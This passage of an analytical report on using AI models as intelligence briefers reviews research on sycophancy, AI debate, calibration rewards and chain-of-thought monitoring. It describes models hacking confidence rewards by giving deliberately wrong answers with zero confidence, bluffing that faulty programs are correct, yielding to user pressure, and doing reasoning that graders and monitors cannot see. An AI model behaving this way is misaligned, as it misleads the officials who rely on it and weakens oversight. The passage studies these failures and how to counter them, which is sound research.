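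Perhaps, though this is only a guess, a junior who saw the group dismiss a paraphrase of her point learned what the group would have thought of it, and could not defend it without revealing that it was hers. The ranks were temporary and nobody's career was at stake, so an analyst whose job was at risk might value the anonymity more. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that keeping an objector anonymous makes her feel protected.

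An earlier experiment, reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), modestly supports the milder version. An AI devil's advocate made some juniors feel less alone in disagreeing. Their sense of safety rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### Pushing a model both ways

An AI briefer doesn't need protection from its colleagues, but the reader's opinion can still shift its answer. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures this effect by asking a model the same question under opposite pressures. A prompt might end by saying "I'm certain" the answer is yes, or "I'm certain" it is no. Neither statement adds evidence, so a model that changes its answer is responding to the pressure.

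The score compares how often the model says yes under each:

S = log₁₀[(P(yes, pushed towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes, pushed towards no) + τ)]

Here P is a share of the questions, and τ is one millionth, included to prevent division by zero. A model that answers yes to 80% of questions when pushed towards yes and to 40% when pushed towards no scores log₁₀(2), or 0.30. A score of zero means the user's pressure made no difference overall, and a negative score means it shifted the answers in the opposite direction.

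The researchers tested six models on 500 items from each of three collections: Reddit disputes in which the model had to say whether the writer was at fault, pairs of answers from which it had to choose the better one, and contested yes-or-no questions. None of the items has an agreed right answer.

| Task | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who was at fault | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 |
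| Which answer is better | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 |
| Contested questions | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 |

The sixth model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.64 on the contested questions. More confident users generally had more influence, especially when they phrased the suggestion as a command. When Llama had to choose between two answers, its score rose from 0.28 for "consider that maybe it's A" to 1.83 for the version with "certainly". This pattern is worrying for an AI briefer because ministers often sound certain.

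Mistral's highest single score was 5.97, out of a possible maximum of about 6. This means that Mistral nearly always chose A when told to consider that the answer was certainly A, and almost never when told the opposite. It doesn't mean that Mistral was a million times more sycophantic than a neutral model. The score also depends on which answer the researchers count. The model that said yes 80% and 40% of the time said no 20% and 60% of the time, so counting "no" would have given the same behaviour a score of log₁₀(3), or 0.48. The scores are therefore better for comparing models on one task than for comparing tasks.

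### Telling a model not to flatter

Bhalla and Gligorić then tried two remedies on the contested questions. The first was to instruct the models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence their answers. This helped some models a little, but it helped least when users sounded most certain. It made Llama agree with users more, and it made Haiku, which already tended to move away from users' views, more contrary. The paper is inconsistent about Claude Opus, describing it as partly improved in one place and overcorrected in another.

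The second remedy makes the model argue against the user's assumption before it answers. After seeing ten worked examples, the model follows five steps: it states what the user suggests, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, says what it would answer if it ignored the user, and gives a final answer.

This brought most models close to zero. Under confident pressure, Opus fell from 1.40 to 0.02, and under moderate pressure, Llama fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Gemma still scored 0.37 when users sounded certain. Haiku went to −0.37, meaning it said yes less than half as often to a user who was certain of yes as to one who was certain of no, so a user who noticed this could get the answer they wanted by insisting on the opposite.

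The researchers checked that models had not reached zero by giving the same answer every time. They also gave Claude Sonnet explicit evidence for or against a claim, and it still responded to that evidence. This second check is important because a briefer that ignored evidence as well as pressure would be worthless. Repeating it on the other five models would be useful.

The comparison between the remedies was not quite fair. With the plain instruction, the model had to answer in a single word, while with the five steps it could write out its reasoning and had ten examples to follow. Some of the improvement may come from those advantages and not from considering the opposite assumption. A fairer test would let the model reason at the same length without that step. The experiment also used short answers about matters of opinion, and counting yes and no answers would not detect a briefing that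 leaves out unwelcome facts.

Even so, the result shows that adding "do not flatter the reader" to a system's instructions, the easiest safeguard to install, can make things worse. An agency should measure the effect on its own model and questions before relying on it.

### Two models before a judge

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the true answer would have an advantage.

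Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In a 2023 test, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Judges did better after a debate than after "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In 2024 experiments, debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer more accurately.

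These tests mostly used questions with known answers, and the experimenters assigned the sides. A debater told to defend the wrong answer might have believed it, so the tests were weak evidence about whether sincerity helps. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first asked four models for their views on 300 moral and controversial questions. They asked each question five times and then in reworded form, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated a consistent answer as the model's belief, but conceded that this is a fairly weak measure.

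Each model then chose a side to defend, after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they had no information about the judge. A model that can pick its own position may therefore choose the one that will please the judge, even when its task is to argue.

In the debates themselves, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no such character and was told to be objective. Models argued both for and against their own earlier answers, in three turns of about 200 words. They won more often when defending those answers. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without knowing which side that model favoured, it rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the other side more.

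The judge's own opinions may explain the first finding more simply than Irving's assumption does. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whoever was arguing. If the judge and the debaters had formed similar opinions in training, a model defending its own view would often have been defending the judge's view too, and would then have won without being any more convincing. Human judges, or several models known to hold different views, could help settle this.

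The judge also favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying. An agency that let its red-team model speak last might mistake this advantage for a good objection. To avoid this, both debaters can write each round at the same time.

Intelligence questions fall between a reading test and a moral dilemma, because they have an answer but the judge may not learn it for years. The closest recent test is probably by Rahman and colleagues, who in 2025 used debates to help people with mainstream or sceptical views assess claims about Covid-19 and the climate. According to their title, debate "aids assessment of controversial claims". But the facts needed to check those claims were already available, which is rarely true of a foreign cabinet's plans.

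### A doubt or only an objection?

The debates show that a model can argue well for a position that it rejects when asked neutrally. If an official orders a model to object to a briefing, he therefore can't tell from its objection whether it doubts the briefing, and a polished argument may even be slight evidence that it doesn't. An invented objection can still be correct and worth an analyst's time, but a safeguard against self-censorship should recover something that the model would have reported to a neutral reader.

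An experiment could test this in separate sessions, so that no answer influences the next. Staff would first ask the model a neutral question, such as how likely a government is to close a strait. They would then ask for a briefing for a reader who hopes the strait will stay open, and finally tell the model to attack that briefing. Suppose the model gives a closure a 60% chance when asked neutrally but only 40% in the briefing. If its objection raises the evidence behind the 20-point difference, the assignment has brought out a doubt that the briefing omitted. If the neutral answer is also 40%, the model had no higher estimate to bring out, however forceful its objection sounds.

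Staff could test whether an objection is connected to the model's judgment by removing the problem it describes and asking the neutral question again. In this invented example, the briefing relies on a source who says the navy has no orders to close the strait.

| The objector's complaint | Neutral estimate of a closure | Estimate after staff remove the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The source left the ministry two years ago | 60% | 45% |
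| The briefing does not discuss the weather | 60% | 60% |

To test the first complaint, staff change the file so that the source still works at the ministry. The estimate falls, so doubt about the source was probably one reason it had been high. To test the second, they add a weather report of the usual kind, and the estimate doesn't change. The model seems to have complained about the weather because it had to complain about something. Answers vary from run to run, so staff would need to repeat each question many times.

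They should also have the model attack briefings that experts have checked and found sound. If it attacks those just as fiercely and predicts disaster just as often, readers should ignore its tone and look only at the evidence it cites. The test cases would have to be new or unpublished, because a model asked to challenge the 2002 estimate on Iraq was very probably trained on what the inspectors found. Its objections to the claim about aluminium tubes could come from those findings rather than from any doubt about the estimate.

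## Can a separate reward for honesty offset the pull of approval?

A developer can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right and, once the truth is known, reward it for how accurate that probability was. If readers prefer briefings that sound certain, their approval will push the stated probability up. How much the honesty reward can offset this depends on whether the developer keeps the two rewards separate.

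### Paying for an honest probability

Models that learn to solve maths problems usually earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a careful proof, and a confident mistake costs no more than admitting ignorance, so the model gains nothing by reporting its doubts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence after each answer and changed the reward to

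R = c − (q − c)².

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which researchers also use to score analysts' forecasts. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%. An honest model's expected reward is p², which grows with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

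Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to work with incomplete information, as analysts do. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

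| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment on maths, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy hardly changed.

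A well-calibrated model can still fail to show a reader which answers to doubt. A model that is right 62% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 62% confidence in every answer. When the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones, the right answer had the higher confidence in about 69% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The trained model could also be confident in two contradictory answers, especially on unfamiliar subjects. An agency could easily check for this by asking in separate sessions how likely a strait is to close and how likely it is to stay open, then seeing whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

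The new reward reduced calibration error far more than an instruction did. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its own uncertainty, its error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09, even when they told it to skip that analysis.

### Adding approval to the same reward

These experiments had no reader who wanted a particular answer or liked a confident tone. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer also rewards the model for sounding sure, and adds λq to the formula, where λ is the strength of this approval. The expected reward becomes

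p² − (q − p)² + λq,

which is highest at q = p + λ/2, or at 1 if that sum is larger than 1. With λ at 0.5, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right earns most by stating 85%.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward without approval | Expected reward with approval, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 85% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The Brier score still keeps the model from claiming certainty, so the honesty reward partly offsets the pull of approval. But an official who reads "85%" cannot tell that 25 of those points came from the reward for sounding sure. If the developer knew λ and it never changed, he could subtract λ/2 from every report. Real approval is harder to correct for, because readers may like confidence in welcome judgments and caution in unwelcome ones.

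### Too much weight on honesty

The developer could give the Brier score more weight. If he multiplies it by k, the best report becomes p + λ/(2k), so with k at 25 the exaggeration shrinks to one percentage point. But the model can then deliberately give a wrong answer, state a confidence close to zero, and get an almost perfect calibration score. With these numbers, this brings a higher total reward than answering honestly whenever the model's best answer has less than a 94% chance of being right.

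Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this kind of cheating, which they call confidence reward hacking, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Without a reward for approval, an honest answer earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing. The honest answer is always worth giving if k is at most 1, as in the original formula. If k is 2, it is worth giving only when it is at least 50% likely to be right.

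Researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters, under several versions of the reward and measured its accuracy on questions with some of the sources removed.

| Difficulty | Correctness only | Original formula (k = 1) | Double weight on the Brier score (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

Doubling the weight reduced accuracy the most, relative to its starting level, on hard questions, as the theory predicts. But the size of the effect was unpredictable. It was negligible on one collection of maths problems, while on another accuracy fell to almost zero. When the researchers used the Brier score alone, with no reward for being right, accuracy fell to almost zero on every collection. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

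Such a model would please a developer who looked only at calibration. For an agency, it would be like an analyst who avoids every difficult judgment so that she can't be wrong, a practice the US analytic standards forbid. Anyone who trains a model this way therefore needs to track how many hard questions it still answers, as well as its calibration.

Tan and colleagues also derive a general test for whether a reward encourages both honest confidence and the best available answer. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. To pass, f′(q)/(q − 1) must equal g′(q)/q at every q, and neither ratio may be positive. A right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. In the original formula, both ratios are −2. Approval adds λ to both f′(q) and g′(q), which makes the ratios unequal whenever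 λ is above zero, so even a small reward for sounding sure removes the guarantee.

Many rewards pass this test, and some of them punish overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. In experiments with three small models, those rewards generally led to more cautious reports, and rewards that punished overconfidence less led to bolder ones. A developer could choose between them to correct a model that is consistently overconfident or underconfident, but would first need enough scored judgments to know which it is.

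### Scoring the confidence report by itself

In the approval example, the developer can restore the honest 60% by rewarding the stated confidence only with −(q − c)², so that correctness and approval affect only the answer. The training procedure must then be able to reward the answer and the stated confidence separately.

Ma, Wen and colleagues built such a procedure in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a number stating its confidence. The correctness reward adjusts the model only through the words before the marker, and the confidence reward only through the number after it. This should also remove most of the incentive to give up on hard questions, because the confidence reward no longer affects the choice of answer.

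Ma and colleagues separated the rewards for a different reason. They prove, under some assumptions, that when a model is overconfident, the adjustment that most improves its accuracy also tends to raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. A single combined reward therefore pushes the model in conflicting directions during training. This result is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best final behaviour but not how easily training reaches it.

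On five sets of competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with separate rewards got 60.8% right, with a calibration error of 0.128. With the combined reward, it got 56.5% right, with an error of 0.139. Ordinary training for correctness gave 60.4%, but only 57.4% for the version that states its confidence in words. Compared with that version, the combined reward lowered accuracy by only about one point. When Ma and colleagues recombined the rewards but kept the rest of their method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled to 0.258, which is better evidence that the separation itself helped.

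Tan and colleagues' confidence reward uses the plain distance between the stated confidence and a target instead of the squared distance, and they point out that it is not a proper scoring rule. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the same question that were right. Suppose the two count equally, the model is right 60% of the time, and it cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The target is then about 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Stating 80% confidence, rather than the true 60%, gives the smallest average distance because the higher target comes up more often. The measured calibration was still good, but a developer who wants honest probabilities could keep the separation and use the squared distance.

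A stricter separation is to have a second model, which never receives approval, report the confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on the others, slightly worse than a single model trained with their combined reward, and the method required running two large models. The extra computation may be worthwhile for an AI briefer, because rewards applied to different parts of one model's text still adjust the same network, and a habit learned from approval could spread to the confidence report.

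Neither arrangement controls the briefing's wording. A model could write that the government "will surely" back down and put 60% in a box below, and a busy official would remember the sentence, not the number. Software could flag wording that does not match the number. Under the US standards, for instance, 60% corresponds to "likely".

### When training teaches a model to bluff

Many briefings give a verdict instead of a probability, and often only one of the possible verdicts can be proved. Inspectors can confirm a warning by finding a secret factory, but they can hardly prove that no such factory exists. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this imbalance with small models that judged computer programs. A model can prove that a program is faulty by giving an input that makes the program fail, but no number of tests can prove that a program is correct.

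Their reward gives the model b whenever it calls a program correct, without checking the claim. It gives r when the model calls a program faulty and its example of a failure works. The model can therefore always earn b by bluffing that a faulty program is correct. If it can find a working example with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so the model should stay honest when pr is larger than b.

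Approval of reassuring briefings could work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns one point whenever it reports that sanctions are working, and that experts can verify 40% of its warnings that the sanctions are failing. A verified warning then has to earn more than 2.5 points, or training will favour reassurance. Because the 40% is the share of warnings the model can support, rather than the share that are true, a model could learn to reassure its readers where evidence is scarce, even if its warnings are usually right.

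Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups, including two programming models, several versions of a logic puzzle, and school maths problems with "I don't know" as the safe answer. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where it was right. No run that started with pr above b collapsed. Some runs that started with pr just above b became less honest at first, because the model was also learning to answer "correct" for correct programs, and this made it more likely to give the same answer for faulty ones.

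Just below the line, the outcome depended on whether the reward came from a real check. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with honest attempts rewarded at random, as often as the untrained model would have succeeded. The average reward was the same at the start, but finding better proof brought no extra reward. On one logic task with pr at 95% of b, all four runs with the real check lost much of their honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while honesty collapsed in all four runs with random rewards. With a real check, the model's attempts succeeded more often as training went on, and honesty survived if this happened before bluffing had replaced the attempts.

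Increasing the reward for honest warnings eventually backfired. When pr was three times b, the two programming models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct at the end of training, down from 80% and 74% before it. An AI briefer trained with too large a reward for bad news might raise the alarm about policies that are working. The researchers had more success when they started with a high reward and reduced it once the model's attempts had improved. On the harder logic task, three such runs never fell below 67% honesty, while runs that began with the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15% and only partly recovered.

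They also tested whether a model that had learned to bluff still carried information about the truth in its internal activity. Before this training, they fitted a simple test to that activity to tell whether a statement followed from the given facts. After honesty collapsed, the test still ranked a true statement above a false one in 92% to 99% of random pairs. But its original cutoff no longer worked, and it classed most of the false statements as true, as the model's own answers did. The information was therefore still present, but in a shifted form. This resembles an analyst withholding a judgment more closely than does Wang and colleagues' finding in Llama 3.1, where a strong preference for the right answer seems never to have formed. However, the result comes from one small model solving artificial puzzles, and much larger models may behave differently.

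### Keeping reasoning away from graders

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may contain a doubt that the final briefing leaves out. If graders also score the reasoning, training can teach the model to write reasoning that graders like, and overseers may lose a useful source of evidence. Some developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders.

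OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that this separation failed for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough such pressure would make reasoning less revealing, and still aims to avoid grading the reasoning. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees.

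Anthropic had similar failures. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to the reward. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models.

A leak of this size might do little harm if the developer holds the model close to its starting point during training. If graders see only 8% of the reasoning, the reward advantage of 0.5 in the earlier approval example shrinks to an average of 0.04. With β at 0.25, the odds of the favoured text then rise by about 17%, whereas the full advantage multiplied them by about 7.4. Some developers, including Damani and colleagues, train without this restraint, and even a slight advantage can then keep building up.

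Hiding a model's reasoning from graders resembles the confidentiality an ombudsman offers an analyst, since both are meant to keep a candid account from having consequences for whoever gave it. An analyst has to believe the promise before she will talk, and one broken promise can silence her colleagues too. Hiding a model's reasoning works without such trust, because training can't directly reward or punish text that isn't used to calculate the reward. But an analyst can complain if someone reveals her name, while a model gives no sign that its reasoning has leaked to the graders, so the developer has to check for leaks.

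Overseers may read the hidden reasoning, which is protected mainly for that purpose. But if staff read "the minister won't like this" in a model's reasoning and retrain the model until such sentences disappear, they have graded the reasoning, and the model may still be shading its briefings for the minister. It would be safer to correct the rewards that caused the shading and use the reasoning only to check whether the correction worked.

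Training on the final answer can change even reasoning that no grader sees, as the title of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* indicates. Models may also write down less of their reasoning. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist has warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor. If a model reaches its conclusion without writing down the steps, hiding its written reasoning from graders protects very little.

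### Judgments that nobody can score

All these confidence rewards depend on c, which records whether the answer was right. Like the trainer who penalises agreement with false beliefs, the developer would have to train on resolved questions and hope that the training carries over to unresolved ones. In Damani and colleagues' first experiment, the calibration error was 0.03 on the trained task and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. That was better than ordinary training, but an official who relied on the stated probabilities could still be badly misled.

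The record also has to be independent of the reader's wishes. A scoring rule rewards the model for predicting what the scorer will record, whether or not the record is true. Suppose a welcome judgment has a 60% chance of being right, and the scorer marks half of all wrong but welcome judgments as right. The scorer will then mark the judgment right 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), so the model gets the most reward by stating 80% confidence. Separating the honesty reward from the approval reward would not help, because the bias is in the record.

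Calibration doesn't prevent omissions either. Suppose a model's briefing on sanctions gives a 70% chance that exports will fall this year and an 80% chance that the currency will weaken, and both figures are well calibrated. The briefing leaves out that the government has found a foreign lender who will cover its losses. The omission leads the official reading it to conclude that the sanctions are working, but it doesn't lower the model's calibration score. Rewarding calibration gives the model a reason to state an honest probability if someone asks how likely the government is to run short of money, but no reason to raise the question itself.

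## Can a model be trained to disagree only as far as the evidence warrants?

Calibrated disagreement means departing from the reader's view exactly as far as the evidence warrants. Officials often dispute briefings, and when one does, the model's next estimate should depend on how much evidence his reply contains. Scoring a model's stated confidence doesn't teach this by itself, because a model can be well calibrated when it works alone and still give way when someone objects.

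### How far should an estimate move?

Suppose a model puts the chance that a government is secretly arming a militia at 30%. The official reading the briefing says he is sure that it is, and gives no reason. His word is still slight evidence. If he would say this 60% of the time when such a claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false, his assertion is 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio:

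new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.51, which is a probability of about 34%. Suppose instead that the official says nothing, but a new intelligence report arrives that is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71, and the probability to about 63%. The table compares these warranted estimates with those of two invented models.

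| What the model learns | Warranted estimate | Sycophantic model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official says he is sure | 34% | 60% | 30% |
| A new report supports the claim | 63% | 63% | 35% |

Moving from 30% to 60% would be right only if the official's word had a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The stubborn model treats a strong report as if its ratio were about 1.3. The stubborn model would still score better on a test that counted only how often models give in to their readers.

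The right ratio depends on what the official knows. If he has just spoken to the militia's commander, his word may deserve far more weight than a ratio of 1.2 gives it. If he is repeating what the same model told him last week, his word deserves no weight, because the model would be counting its own judgment twice.

The same mistake can mislead the official. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a reader who updates by Bayes' rule, but treats a sycophantic system's evidence as independent, becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. Suppose an official is 60% sure of the claim and asks for relevant reports. The model picks three that fit his view, and he assumes each is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. His odds rise from 1.5 to 12, a probability of 92%. But the model would have found three supportive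 reports whether or not he was right, so they should not have changed his confidence.

### Teaching a model to ignore opinions

An early method from Wei and colleagues trains a model to give the right answer regardless of the user's opinion. The developer takes statements known to be true or false and attaches an invented person's opinion to each at random. Because the opinion matches the right answer only by chance, following it doesn't help the model. The developer leaves out statements that the model can't already judge correctly, and mixes in ordinary examples of good responses.

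O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried this on Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. On questions about language research, the share of answers that sided with the user fell from 91% to 49%, about the rate expected if the model ignored the user. On philosophy questions it fell only from 90% to 80%, and on 53 open-ended prompts the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 48%. The team's own method retrains only the roughly 3% of neurons that best predict sycophancy. It lowered the share on philosophy questions to 50%, but raised the share on political questions from 50% before any training to 80%.

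None of these tests checks whether the model still changes its answer for a good reason, so a model that ignored everybody would do well on most of them.

### Pairing good persuasion with bad

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to resist or accept persuasion depending on which led to more right answers. They had two small models argue about trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some in an accepting role and some in a resistant one, and the conversation branched from each. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer further along its branch. They then paired replies to the same message that gave different answers, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. In half of the pairs the higher-scoring reply was a resistant one,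 and in the other half it was an accepting one.

They tested the result on new conversations. In half of these, someone argued against a right answer, and in the other half someone offered a right answer to replace a wrong one. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

| Training | Kept the right answer | Accepted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% |
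| Accepting only | 42% | 66% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% |

Training the model only to resist left it almost unable to accept a correction. It also didn't make the model more resistant, perhaps because the model learned in some runs to refuse to answer. The same training raised the average resistance of two smaller models from about 26% to 60%, but they then accepted only about a fifth of the right answers offered to them.

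Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that they could predict almost perfectly when a balanced model would change its answer from the probabilities it had assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference, which is encouraging. But the model was mostly comparing the answers with its existing knowledge, which works for trivia but is riskier for intelligence. An intelligence report is most valuable when it describes something nobody expected, and a model that judges plausibility by its existing knowledge could dismiss such a report.

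### Rewarding the right amount of movement

Trivia training teaches a model when to switch answers but not how far to move a probability. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, base the reward on the size of the change. They ask a model how likely a claim is before it sees some evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They use these three numbers to calculate the probability that Bayes' rule gives, and compare it with the probability the model states after seeing the evidence. This requires no answer key, so they can also use moral questions.

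To see how much of a shift is due to the user in particular, the paper compares "I believe" with the same belief attributed to a named stranger. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the user's belief raised the log-odds by 1.16 on average, which would take the estimate in the militia example from 30% to 58%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the shift was 0.15, which would take the estimate only to 33%.

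They then trained the small Llama model in two ways. The first method trained it to imitate 600 of its own most consistent answers, and the second trained it to prefer whichever of two candidate probabilities was closer to the Bayesian one. The first method reduced the shift from 1.16 to 0.78, which would still move a probability of 30% to 48%. The second reduced it to 0.70, which would still move 30% to 46%.

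These gains are less reliable than they look. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, the first method increased the shift from 0.51 to 0.77. The method also reduced the model's favouritism towards the user partly by making it defer to everybody. When the model answered each question once, a stranger's opinion made almost no difference before training but accounted for most of the shift afterwards.

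The reward has two further problems. First, Atwell and colleagues calculate the target from the evidence alone, so even the warranted move from 30% to 34% counts as an error. A developer could treat the official's opinion as another piece of evidence, but would then have to decide what ratio to assign it. Second, a model can apply Bayes' rule consistently and still reach a wrong conclusion if it greatly overrates a bad source.

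Sycophancy can also make a model that updates too little look more accurate. Suppose a report should raise a model's estimate that a claim is true from 30% to 63%, but the model raises it only to 45%. An official then says he believes the claim, and the model goes to 62%. That is almost right, but the model would have given him a bad estimate if he had believed the opposite. Atwell and colleagues found that, in most of their models, a user's opinion reduced the error whenever the model had been updating too little.

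### What resisting pressure costs

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often models give way without evidence and, separately, how often the same models learn from it. A model first answers a question alone. If the answer is right, a user suggests a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" Unsupported yielding is the share of right answers the model then drops. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a short reference note supporting the right one, and rational updating is the share of wrong answers it then corrects. The team also presented the same note as the user's own claim. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and algebra.

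| Model, before any intervention | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating, from a note | Rational updating, same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

Both Llama models abandoned correct answers under pressure without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. All four models made less use of a note when the user presented it as his own. A model could therefore give a genuine report less weight when an official passes it on than when the same text appears in a file. This error is the opposite of sycophancy.

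The researchers trained each model to resist pressure, update on evidence, or do both. One method used pairs of better and worse replies, and the other had the model imitate the better ones. Each row below covers 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions. For models trained on only one behaviour, a trade-off means the training met its aim but the other behaviour got worse. For models trained on both, it means some measures improved while others got worse.

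| Training | Method | Met its aim | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | Pairs | 12 | 9 |
| Update on evidence | Pairs | 13 | 7 |
| Both | Pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Resist pressure | Imitation | 13 | 9 |
| Update on evidence | Imitation | 14 | 9 |
| Both | Imitation | 13 | 6 |

These counts don't distinguish small losses from large ones. The worst result came from training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on fact-checking questions. Its yielding fell by 33 percentage points, but its updating from reference notes fell by 54. Training it on both kinds of example still reduced yielding by 26 points, and updating rose by about one. On algebra, however, the same joint training made Llama 3.1 yield 11 points more often. Qwen3, which had yielded least to begin with, yielded more on all four sets of questions after training on pairs that were supposed to make it resist.

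Ma and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to yielding and to updating. On the questions about misconceptions, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons were on both lists, when chance would produce almost no overlap. They also measured the average direction in which pressure and evidence each shifted a model's internal activity. The similarity between the two directions averaged between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

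Some of this overlap may come merely from the effect of receiving a reply, since both measurements compare a conversation in which someone has replied with one in which nobody has. A comparison with a neutral reply, such as "thank you", would help to separate that effect from the rest of the overlap.

They propose removing the part that the two directions share. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity as it answers, without retraining it. Before steering, the team subtracted from the yielding direction its component along the updating direction, and vice versa. With this change, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. But they tried it on only about 120 questions, and for Llama 3.2 the best setting's 1.3-point gain in updating amounts to one extra question. The researchers call this work preliminary, which seems right.

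The test has a weakness that a developer should not copy into training. Every reference note supported the right answer, so a model could get a perfect score by accepting anything labelled as a note and rejecting any message that ends in "are you sure?" An AI briefer also has to read forged documents and reports from mistaken sources. Its training would need to include some notes that deserve little weight and some users who object for good reasons.

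### The same trade-off in leading models

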